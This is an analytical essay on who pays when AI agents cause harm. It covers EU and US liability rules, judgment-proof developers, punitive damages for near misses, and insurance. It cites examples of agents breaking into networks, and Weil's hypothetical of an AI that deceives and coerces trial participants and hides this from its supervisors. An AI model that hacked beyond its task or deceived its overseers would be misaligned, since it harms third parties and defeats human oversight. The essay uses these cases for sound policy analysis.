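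Under the new directive, the patient must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer can challenge these presumptions.

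An extortionist's involvement would not reduce the developer's liability if a defect in the agent also caused the harm. The developer could not exclude liability to the patient by contract either. It could still defend itself by showing that, while the product was under its control, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Member states can restrict this defence. It could matter a great deal for AI because developers say they have trouble discovering unexpected behaviour in new models.

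The hospital and the cafeteria firm cannot claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. It covers death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used professionally. A nurse who lost family photographs might have a claim, but the hospital would have to rely on its own country's ordinary liability law and would usually need to prove fault.

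The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made those claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Businesses as well as individuals could have used it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so injured people in Europe now have a fairly strong remedy, while other claimants rely on national rules that vary by country.

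European judges may also be less willing than developers hope to separate a company from what its AI produces. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for false AI-written search summaries. The court rejected the argument that users could check the answers themselves and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. Breaking into a computer is a different kind of wrong, but a developer that told the hospital its agent was to blame would face similar scepticism.

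### The October 2026 dispute

Treasury Secretary Bessent and David Sacks, who previously led White House AI policy, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump added that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of control. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the White House's AI task force warned developers to report incidents immediately and repair any harm. It said that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but according to Eastland, it did not specify the consequences it threatened.

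Legal experts say that current cybersecurity and product liability law may not be strong enough, and that there are few precedents on who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful a developer must be. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) agrees with the administration that liability can be a powerful tool but wants the law changed first. Some Republicans also disagree with the White House. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that Josh Hawley called for new AI regulation at a Senate hearing on 30 September, which put him at odds with much of his party.

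Bessent's argument supports liability more than it supports existing law, because the developer's knowledge of its own agent does not help the hospital if no court will make the developer pay. The best case for leaving the law alone is that judges can adapt it gradually, as they did for railways and cars, without Congress having to guess how agents will develop. But that requires lawsuits, which each take years, so a developer deciding this month whether to restrict an agent has to guess what courts will eventually decide. In November the White House itself moved towards easing liability for companies that report incidents.

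### Three federal proposals

Representative Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act covers only hacking, but it would make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, is mainly about safety requirements but also covers liability. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and were still asking for comments on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline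 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

| Proposal | Who would be liable | To whom | Standard | Would reasonable care protect the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Third parties harmed by agents | Strict liability | No |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Hacking victims, and the state in criminal cases | Developers must put reasonable limits on hacking skills | Yes, if the limits were reasonable |
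| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Third parties | Liability for a model's unintended actions | Not settled in the outline |

The CLAIM Act would help the injured patient most, because they would no longer need to prove what the developer should have done. Suppose it also removed any doubt about duty, leaving only the 60% chance of proving causation. In the running example, the developer would expect to pay $60 million a year without the safeguard and $30 million with it, so it would spend up to $30 million on the safeguard, compared with $21.6 million under negligence. Society would still gain from spending up to $50 million. The hospital's position depends on whether the final text treats lost revenue as harm. The text will also need to define who counts as the developer when one company trains the model and another builds the agent.

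The Hawley-Murphy bill deals with the intent problem more directly. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators argued civil and criminal liability would give makers and users more incentive to prevent attacks. Prosecutors could also act when victims could not afford to sue. However, the parties would again argue about breach in court, this time over what counts as "reasonable limits". Security teams use the same hacking skills to find and repair weaknesses, so a limit that protected the hospital from one attacker might weaken its own defences. The bill would also not cover a catastrophe that involved no hacking, such as a model helping someone to make a pathogen.

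The SAFE AI Act's clause could cover more than hacking, but "unintended" needs a careful definition. The agent was trying to make a booking, so its break-in was plainly unintended. If an extortionist orders such an attack, the user intends it but the developer does not. A clause that counted only the user's intentions would exclude deliberate misuse, which may be the more likely cause of a catastrophe. The bill would set a minimum that states could exceed, so victims might still have stronger claims under state law.

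Other proposals stay closer to existing doctrine. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim. According to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a developer could be liable for a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Individuals, groups, and federal and state attorneys general could sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would place a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September Senate negotiators were considering another duty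 of care, in a draft that would also override state AI laws. A federal duty would remove one uncertainty for the patient, but the patient would be worse off if Congress also displaced a stronger state claim.

New Jersey's bill A5607 would classify chatbots as products and make their providers liable even if they took all reasonable care, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). The bill was before an Assembly committee in November. Its wording may exclude the patient, who never used the agent, because it describes a duty to prevent injury "to a user".

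### Proposals to protect developers

Other lawmakers think developers already face too much liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. VentureBeat (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a transparency requirement. It would protect a developer from civil liability for errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish and maintain information about the product, including its known limitations and failure modes. The shield would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, according to the bill text on Congress.wiki.

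Lummis argues that current rules expose developers to unlimited legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools. A doctor who knows where a model tends to fail can check its advice, and can be sued for failing to do so. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) sets out the broader argument that immunity could be a "carrot" for developers that accept outside audits and disclose their practices. Developers would have less reason to hide what they know if they weren't afraid of being sued.

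This reasoning works better for a doctor's patient than for the patient in the hospital case. No professional was checking the agent's work when the agent broke into the network, and the RISE Act would not protect the developer there. If lawmakers extended similar immunity to catastrophic harm, they would remove the damages that are supposed to justify expensive safeguards. The disclosures would then have to lead developers to take enough extra care to make up for it.

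Supporters of immunity also say that liability discourages innovation. LawAI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, which should not stop a system whose benefits are larger. But a developer does not collect all of those benefits, so liability could still stop some systems that do more good than harm. LawAI's argument is more convincing for a model that earns its developer billions of dollars than for one the developer gives away.

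### Would liability end open-weight release?

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then download the model, change it and run it privately. Suppose the delivery company's agent used such a model, and a stranger had removed its safeguards before the company downloaded it. The original developer could not have monitored the agent and cannot recall the copies.

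Critics say that making the developer pay in such cases would end open-weight release. *The Wrong Fix*, an attack on New York's RAISE Act, compares this to making Ford responsible whenever a criminal misuses one of its cars. From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* similarly calls for federal law to separate users' liability from researchers'. Researchers and small companies rely on open models, and a developer that earns little from publishing one has little reason to risk billion-dollar damages.

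Many proposals already make some allowance for cases where someone else modifies a developer's system. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a system can become liable for it. The EU directive treats someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control as its manufacturer, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The Future of Life Institute's model bill also makes an exception for altered models, but, according to its summary, only if the alteration is both substantial and unforeseeable. The main disagreement is over foreseeability. People routinely strip the safeguards from open models, so a developer can foresee it, and the exception might not help in the most important cases.

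A complete exemption for developers who publish their model weights would create a different problem. In a statement to the Senate, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI warned that penalising developers when someone steals their weights, without restricting publication, could encourage them to publish the weights to avoid liability, since public weights cannot be stolen. Arnold suggested combining strict liability with a safe harbour that developers could apply for, or limiting liability to the largest developers.

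Limiting liability in this way would not affect most open-weight releases. The largest developers might still stop publishing their most capable models, which may be the right result for a model that could help a stranger cause a $10 billion disaster. The developer can't add a safeguard after release, so not publishing may be its only effective precaution. But open models bring large benefits to people who pay nothing for them, so liability for every foreseeable modification could prevent some releases that would have done more good than harm.

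## Why the threat of damages weakens as the possible harm grows

Even if the victims of an AI disaster win every legal argument against the developer, they can't collect more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay the full award, and even a very rich company is judgment-proof if the award is large enough. The developer can foresee this, so the limit on what it could pay weakens its reason to take care.

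### A developer can lose only what it has

Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes them liable for $30,000, as Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Let W be the most a developer can lose. If W is smaller than the harm H, a developer facing strict liability chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x)W

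instead of x + p(x)H. It stops spending where −p′(x)W = 1, and because W is smaller than H, it gets there before reaching the best level of care.

In the running example, a $20 million safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. Suppose the developer has $2 billion to lose and courts always hold it strictly liable. It expects to pay $20 million a year in damages without the safeguard and $10 million with it. The safeguard saves the developer only half of what it costs, so the developer doesn't buy it.

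Under strict liability, the developer would buy the safeguard only if W exceeded $20 million / 0.005, the $4 billion threshold from earlier. Under negligence, buying the safeguard saves the full 1% of W, so W only has to exceed $20 million / 0.01, or $2 billion. The developer in the example is exactly at that threshold. Shavell showed more generally that limited assets weaken both rules, but weaken strict liability more.

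| Most the developer can lose | Yearly saving from the $20 million safeguard, strict liability | Yearly saving, negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.25 million | $0.5 million |
| $2 billion | $10 million | $20 million |
| $4 billion | $20 million | $40 million |
| $10 billion or more | $50 million | $100 million |

Shavell's model assumes that care takes effort but does not reduce the injurer's wealth. If care costs money, a company that later goes bankrupt has partly paid for it with money its victims would have received. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that strict liability can then lead to more care than a negligence rule. In the running example, this effect is worth about $100,000 a year, which is too little to change the developer's decision.

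W, the company's worth to its owners, includes future profits as well as cash, because owners lose both in bankruptcy. Customers who leave after a disaster reduce the same W, so lost business and damages together can't cost the owners more than the company was worth.

Courts can't solve this problem by awarding higher damages. A developer with $2 billion could lose no more than that, whether a court awarded $10 billion or the $33.3 billion needed to offset a 30% chance of liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticize economists for using the same terms for injurers who cannot pay and injurers who are never caught or sued. The distinction matters because larger awards can offset the chance that an injurer escapes liability, but they add no deterrence once damages exceed what the injurer can pay.

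A judgment-proof developer also has no financial reason to make a catastrophe smaller. Suppose an emergency shutdown system would limit the harm to $4 billion instead of $10 billion. With a 1% yearly chance of disaster, the system would save society $60 million a year on average. The developer would lose its whole $2 billion either way, so the system would save it nothing.

The developer may even prefer designs that rarely fail but cause enormous harm when they do. A 10% yearly chance of a $1 billion harm and a 1% chance of a $10 billion harm both cost society $100 million a year on average. The developer would expect to pay $100 million a year in damages for the first risk but only $20 million for the second.

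Limited assets can also lead a developer to launch products that it should keep off the market. In the earlier example, full strict liability kept the developer out of a new market that would earn it $40 million a year but create the same risk again. If the developer has only $2 billion to lose, it can enter without the safeguard, expect to pay $20 million a year in damages and keep the other $20 million. Strangers bear the remaining $80 million a year of expected harm.

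Such a developer also has little reason to insure itself. If full cover were fairly priced, four-fifths of the premium would go toward losses the developer would never have to bear.

### Rich companies, start-ups and subsidiaries

A company worth $200 billion could pay for all $10 billion of the damage, so its limited assets wouldn't affect its decision about the safeguard. California's SB 53 counts $1 billion of damage as catastrophic, which the company could also pay easily. The problem returns if the harm is much larger. If a model could cause $1 trillion of damage, a safeguard that reduced the yearly chance by 0.5 percentage points would be worth $5 billion a year to society. The company would spend at most $1 billion a year on it, because it can't lose more than the $200 billion it is worth.

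At the other extreme, a start-up with $50 million would spend at most $250,000 a year on a safeguard against the $10 billion harm. A company that size couldn't train a frontier model from scratch, but it could build agents on another company's model or modify one with public weights.

A rich company can also limit the damages it might have to pay by putting risky work in a thinly funded subsidiary. Under limited liability, shareholders, including parent companies, ordinarily lose only what they invested. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, describe the conventional view that the resulting excessive risk-taking is a necessary drawback of raising capital efficiently.

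The protection has exceptions. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about cleaning up hazardous waste, the US Supreme Court held that a parent company is not generally liable for what its subsidiary does. According to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*, the parent can be liable if a court disregards the separation between the companies ("piercing the corporate veil") or if the parent itself ran the polluting operations. If courts applied similar reasoning to AI, a parent whose own engineers decided how to train and release a model might remain liable, while one that only supplied money would have a better defence.

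*Bestfoods* also created a natural experiment. Some federal appeals courts had held parent companies liable more readily than other courts did, so the ruling gave parents new protection in only part of the country. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel compared subsidiaries' pollution in the two parts of the country before and after the ruling. Stronger protection for parents increased subsidiaries' toxic emissions by 5–9%. The increase came mainly from less solvent subsidiaries, as Akey and Appel expected if limited assets were the cause. Subsidiaries invested less in pollution control, and there was no evidence that they produced more. Routine emissions are very different from a rare disaster, but the study shows that companies took less care when a court ruling protected their owners' money.

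### What happened when Texas made oil companies post bonds

Oil and gas wells offer more direct evidence. A company must plug a well at the end of the well's life, or it may leak methane or contaminate groundwater. A small company could avoid the cost by going bankrupt and leaving an "orphan" well. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all operators to post bonds or similar financial guarantees. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set their prices according to a company's finances and safety record.

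Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects using its staggered introduction in Texas. Each company had to comply when it renewed its annual licence between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so companies couldn't choose when the rule applied to them. Boomhower could compare the output of companies that already had bonds with that of companies that didn't yet need them, and look for sudden changes in how many left the industry.

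The rule raised the share of companies leaving that year by about 5 to 7 percentage points. According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, the yearly exit rate rose from 16.5% to 28.3% among the smallest fifth of companies but hardly changed among the largest fifth, from 7.0% to 7.1%. Companies leaving the industry orphaned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three afterwards, a fall of 65% relative to the number of leases they operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter, and the American Economic Association's summary attributes the improvement to small drillers. Most of the production that small companies gave up went to larger ones with better environmental records.

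This is what the judgment-proof model predicts, since the rule most affected companies with the least to lose. The evidence on well blowouts is weaker. They fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, but many records did not identify the company reliably, so these figures cover whole states. Some companies may also have left because they couldn't get a bond, however safe they were. According to the Texas House Research Organization, supporters of a 2003 bill to relax the rules said that small producers had been unable to find reasonably priced bonds since the attacks of September 2001.

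The rule both put more money at stake and gave insurers a reason to screen operators, and Boomhower's results can't show how much each contributed. Those insurers could learn from thousands of wells, whereas an insurer of frontier AI would have little or no record of catastrophes to draw on.

Texas's claim on an insolvent producer's assets also ranked ahead of those of the producer's lenders, an advantage that victims of an AI disaster might lack. Boomhower points out that without such a rule, a company could pledge everything it owned to lenders and leave nothing for victims. A developer that borrows heavily against its data centres could also leave victims with nothing, even if it never meant to avoid liability.

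### Moving the danger to someone who can't pay

The bonds did not end the problem in Texas, where financial safeguards were still not enough to retire thousands of ageing wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). One reason may be that a large company can sell a nearly exhausted well to a small company. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) studied such transfers in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023.

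Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Wells that went from large companies to small ones were about 9 points less likely to have been plugged than wells that large companies kept. Owners may be selling wells to avoid liability, but there are other possible explanations. A small company may have lower running costs and a sound reason to keep an old well available, and the wells that owners sell tend to be less valuable from the start. But the public bears the risk of an unplugged well whatever the seller intended.

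In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for a similar pattern across the US economy. They focused on hazards such as toxic substances that make workers ill many years after exposure. Large damages give a company a strong reason to avoid paying, and the delay gives it time to prepare, such as by handing the dangerous stage of production to a small, separate company that will have few assets when the claims arrive.

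Ringleb and Wiggins used regression analysis to examine the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980, when liability law underwent major changes. They linked these legal changes to substantial changes in the number of small corporations entering risky sectors. This suggests that tougher liability can move danger instead of reducing it. However, founders' motives can't be determined from data on new companies, and a major workplace safety law that Congress passed in 1970 may also have affected entry. The entry of small firms also doesn't show by itself that workers suffered more harm. Akey and Appel's study is better evidence on that point because it measured emissions.

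A frontier developer might do something similar by licensing a risky model to a small company that runs it under its own name. The developer would gain much less from this if the law let victims sue both companies.

### Harms that never reach a solvent defendant

Even a developer with unlimited money might never have to pay damages. Although Weil is one of the strongest supporters of liability for AI, he gives several reasons for this in *The limits of liability* (2024) and in other work that year.

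One reason is that a disaster could be so destructive that the legal system stops working. This wouldn't happen after a $10 billion harm, since courts have reopened after hurricanes that did more damage than that. It could happen after something like an engineered pandemic that kills a large part of the population. Developers would have strong personal reasons to avoid such an outcome, but the prospect of a lawsuit would add almost nothing to them.

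Victims may also be unable to prove what caused their losses. Weil expects most AI harms to be easier to trace than those of climate change, where nobody can link a particular flood to a particular power station. That seems right for a cyberattack that leaves records, but less convincing for a pathogen if investigators never find who made it. Weil also accepts that liability could do little about AI-generated misinformation that changes an election.

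The threat of damages also weakens when harm appears long after release. Hiller, who studied asbestos litigation against the manufacturer Johns-Manville, describes how powerful companies can use long delays and other possible causes of the same diseases to postpone liability and sometimes escape it. AI models can also remain in use for years, especially if someone has copied the weights. Suppose a developer worth $4 billion that would otherwise only just choose to buy the safeguard expects any disaster to come ten years after release. If it discounts future losses at 10% a year, it values a $4 billion loss in ten years at about $1.5 billion today, and the safeguard is worth less than $8 million a year to it. By the time of the disaster, the company may also have closed or paid out its profits to shareholders.

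Courts cannot always make a defendant pay. A court can order a foreign developer to pay, but if the developer has few assets in the country, the victims may have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and even without immunity, damages would only weakly deter officials because they wouldn't be paying with their own money.

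### When one developer makes another hurry

A developer can start a race that leads to harm and owe nothing for it. In 2024 Weil gave the example of Meta publishing its Llama 4 model. If terrorists used a modified copy to build a bioweapon, victims might be able to sue Meta. But suppose Chinese labs learned from the model and began to catch up with OpenAI. If OpenAI responded by taking less care and released a system that hurt people, victims could perhaps sue OpenAI, but a claim against Meta would be hopeless. Several independent decisions would separate Meta's release from the harm, and putting pressure on competitors is normally lawful.

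This gap could matter even if OpenAI had to pay in full for its own harm. In the running example, suppose the developer is rich enough to pay any award, but installing the $20 million safeguard delays its releases and sends $40 million a year of profit to a rival. The safeguard now costs the developer $60 million a year, more than the $50 million it saves in damages. The cost to society is still roughly $20 million, because the rival gains what the developer loses. The developer therefore skips a safeguard that society should want, even under perfectly enforced strict liability.

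The rival faces the same choice, so both may go without the safeguard. If everyone had to install it, neither would lose business to the other, and each would spend $20 million to avoid $50 million in expected damages. This is a good argument for a safety rule that binds all competitors, though it is weaker if a rival in another country can ignore the rule. The size of the problem depends on how much business a company would lose by delaying. If customers would wait three months for a better-tested model, the threat of damages could still be enough to make both companies install the safeguard.

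### A minor tool, or one that needs changing?

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung doubt that tort law can adequately address very large harms, and partly for that reason they give it a secondary role. Weil agrees that existing law doesn't deter such harms well enough, but he would change it to make developers pay for catastrophic risk earlier, through compulsory insurance and extra damages after near misses. In his view, regulators face the same uncertainty about risk and must write rules before seeing how a system fails. He also argues that rules are good at getting companies to adopt known safeguards but give them little reason to look for new ones.

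Weil's last argument is persuasive for frontier AI, where nobody has a complete list of precautions that work. But a developer will search for new safeguards only if it expects to pay for the risk that remains. If it can lose only $2 billion over a $10 billion harm, ordinary strict liability gives it a fifth of the incentive it should have. Weil's proposals might restore some of the missing incentive, though he concedes that damages after near misses would fail if catastrophes tend to happen without smaller incidents first.

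Theory also supports using both tools. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that either liability or regulation can be the better choice when only one is used, but that combining them generally works better still. Shavell also noted that under safety rules, as under negligence, a company that complies may still expand a dangerous business too far.

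How much weight to put on damages therefore depends on the size of the harm compared with what the company owns. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay for a $1 billion harm, so limited assets are no reason to give tort law a minor role there, although problems of proof and competition remain. When the harm would exceed everything the developer owns, ordinary damages can't be the main tool, and the dispute between liability and regulation becomes partly about labels. Weil himself calls compulsory insurance "a bit of a hybrid" between the two, because a developer that could neither find affordable cover nor raise enough capital to insure itself would not be allowed to deploy its system.

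## Charging for catastrophic risk before the catastrophe

A developer with $2 billion to lose has no financial reason to worry about the other $8 billion of a $10 billion harm. Nobody can collect that money after the disaster, so some scholars want to charge developers for the risk earlier. Weil would have courts add the charge to the damages for smaller accidents. Others would make developers pay an insurer or the government in advance.

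### Damages for what could have happened

Courts normally award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to punish malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would also use them after a near miss, a smaller incident showing that a related catastrophe could have happened. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with an average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

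The 0.2% is the risk that the developer should have seen when it deployed the system. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil told Filan that the jury would not have to estimate the chance that AI ever causes human extinction. The jury also shouldn't assume that the developer could have predicted this particular failure. But the way the system failed is evidence about the risk, because a system that fooled its monitors to fill a drug trial might have fooled them for a worse purpose.

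The charge in the example is too low unless a near miss was certain to happen. If the trial had only a one in ten chance of leading to a lawsuit, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To correct this, the court has to divide the charge by the chance of a near miss, just as it would divide ordinary damages by the chance of being held liable.

In the running example, the $20 million safeguard halves the 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe. Suppose it also halves the yearly chance of a related near miss, from 10% to 5%. Catastrophes are then one tenth as likely as near misses, with or without the safeguard. The right charge for each near miss is therefore one tenth of the $8 billion loss that victims could never collect, or $800 million.

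| Expected yearly payment | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages after a catastrophe, up to $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Near-miss charges of $800 million | $80 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Total | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |

The developer now saves as much as society does, so it buys the safeguard. This works only because the developer can afford the charge. Two near misses in quick succession would leave it with $400 million, and it couldn't pay the full charge for a third.

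The charge could also reward the wrong precaution. Suppose a filter would halve near misses but cut the chance of a catastrophe by only a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%. The filter would save the developer $40 million a year in near-miss charges but reduce the uncollectable harm by only $8 million. In Filan's interview, Weil's answer is to put more of the punitive damages on accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely.

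One simple way to do this is to multiply the charge by the ratio of the two reductions, which here is a tenth divided by a half, or one-fifth. The charge falls to $160 million, and the filter saves the developer exactly $8 million. But a developer without the filter would expect to pay only $16 million a year for an $80 million risk, so it would have less reason to limit how widely it deploys the model. Charges for other kinds of near miss would have to make up the difference.

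The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more mechanical rule to limit the discretion of judges and juries. He called it "foom liability", after a slang word for an AI system that rapidly improves itself. A court would count how many items the incident matched on a checklist of ways AI might kill everyone, then increase the punitive damages by a fixed formula. If each match doubled the award, to use an invented figure, an accident with three matches would cost eight times as much as one with none. Weil objected, in the conversation with Filan, that many of the items are matters of degree and that the formula tracks the actual risk only loosely. He would welcome a better formula whose inputs juries could easily estimate, but doesn't think anyone has one yet. An advantage of Hanson's rule is that a developer could work out beforehand roughly what an incident would cost.

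### Would the law allow such awards?

Most of these claims would fail under existing law. Victims must prove malice or recklessness to get punitive damages, and Weil accepts that they could seldom do so in AI cases. He argues that the requirement makes little sense if the aim is deterrence, and that state courts have the power to drop it. But Shavell and fellow economist Mitchell Polinsky made the economic argument for punitive damages decades ago, and courts did not adopt it. Weil told Filan not to expect courts to follow his advice either. He has more hope for legislation, which could also let developers know the rule before the first accident.

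A state legislature can't remove the constitutional limits on punitive damages. The Due Process Clause restricts the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, and the leading Supreme Court cases are *BMW v. Gore* and *State Farm v. Campbell*. In Weil's clinical trial example, the ratio is 200 to 1.

Suppose a court allowed punitive damages of at most nine times the compensatory award. If a near miss in the running example did $10 million of harm, the charge couldn't exceed $90 million. Near-miss charges would then add only $4.5 million a year to the value of the safeguard, and the developer wouldn't buy the safeguard. The court could impose the full $800 million only if the near miss had done about $89 million of harm. A cap on the ratio therefore weakens the proposal most when a near miss reveals a huge risk but hurts few people, which is when the extra charge matters most.

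Weil replies that some precedents support high multiples. He also suggested to Filan that a statute might satisfy much of the Supreme Court's concern that defendants have fair notice. But fair notice doesn't settle what ratio is acceptable. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout, a researcher who studies AI insurance, calls the proposal an unprecedented use of punitive damages that would require a major change across all of tort law. The proposal seems unlikely to become a reliable incentive soon without a statute, and even a statute might not survive in court.

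### Unreliable estimates and missing warnings

Trout also expects courts' estimates of catastrophic risk to be ad hoc and vary widely. If developers can't tell which precautions would lower their payments, they may decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than precautions. Weil answers that regulators would have to estimate the same risks with less evidence. Errors by individual juries also do little damage if they cancel out, because a developer responds to the average award it expects.

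In the running example, any charge between about $200 million and $1.8 billion would make the developer buy the first safeguard and reject the wasteful second one, assuming the second would cut the chance of a near miss from 5% to 4%. A jury could therefore set the charge at a quarter of the right amount, or twice the right amount, without changing either decision.

But jury errors no longer cancel out when awards exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose juries award nothing nine times out of ten and $8 billion the tenth time. The average award is $800 million, which is the correct charge, but a developer with only $2 billion would pay $200 million on average. Very erratic juries would therefore recreate the problem the charge was meant to solve.

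Some catastrophes may come without warning. In the running example, the charges are large enough to justify the safeguard only if at least a quarter of the catastrophic risk is of a kind that also produces near misses. Weil argued to Filan that AI systems could fail in small ways first because they have narrow goals, don't care about being caught, or attempt something ambitious and fail. He also pointed out that developers only have to expect near misses to be likely. If developers respond by taking enough care, few or no near misses need happen.

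The incidents of 2026 support Weil's argument in the case of hacking, where agents have repeatedly broken into systems without causing a disaster. They provide much less evidence about a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Also, a near miss leads to damages only if it injures someone who can sue. The visa applications that Anthropic's model filed, for example, probably gave nobody a claim for substantial damages. The most informative incidents may happen inside a developer's own tests and hurt nobody.

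Developers might also suppress the visible accidents without reducing the underlying danger. Weil acknowledges this risk, and the weighting is meant to reduce it, but a court would have to find out what the developer had done. Suppose a cheap filter halves the yearly chance of a near miss to 5% but leaves the chance of a catastrophe at 1%. Each near miss now represents a one in five chance of catastrophe, so the charge should double to $1.6 billion. If the court keeps charging $800 million, the developer pays half as much on average for the same risk of catastrophe.

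Near-miss damages therefore look most useful for dangers such as hacking, where smaller accidents are fairly common, hurt identifiable people and have the same causes as the catastrophe. Even for these dangers, they are mainly useful as a supplement to a charge that doesn't depend on an accident.

### How insurance could reward care

Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. A developer would start paying as soon as it deployed a dangerous system. Even if the developer were overoptimistic, a more cautious insurer would set the premium using its own risk estimate.

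In the interview with Filan, Weil suggested combining this with licensing. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and require that much cover before deployment. Partial cover would help too. If the law required $2 billion of insurance on top of the developer's own $2 billion, $4 billion would be at stake, just enough for the safeguard to pay for itself. But this holds only if the insurer lowers the premium for developers that have the safeguard.

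Insurance can weaken a developer's incentive to adopt a safeguard if the insurer can't tell which developers have it. Suppose an insurer covers the whole $10 billion loss and charges every developer $75 million a year. The safeguard saves the developer nothing, whereas without insurance it would save $10 million. Economists call this loss of incentive moral hazard. To reduce it, insurers can leave part of each loss uncovered, inspect customers' operations, refuse to cover careless companies and deny claims from those that break the policy's conditions.

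Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance works as regulation if insurers' efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. He argues that insurance has the most potential for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers put less pressure on companies to prevent them and managers find them easiest to ignore. He thinks this applies even to companies as large as Alphabet and Microsoft, which could pay a $20 billion award. For them, the main purpose of insurance would be to counter overconfidence and the race for market share.

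A bond is an alternative to insurance. The company that guarantees a bond can normally reclaim what it pays out from the developer, so the developer has more reason to be careful than it would with insurance. But a bankrupt developer can't repay $10 billion, so the guarantor would face much the same risk as an insurer. A developer could set aside cash instead of using a guarantor, but that is expensive. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for leaving $2 billion idle, the bond would cost $100 million a year, five times as much as the safeguard.

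### Why insurers may get the price wrong

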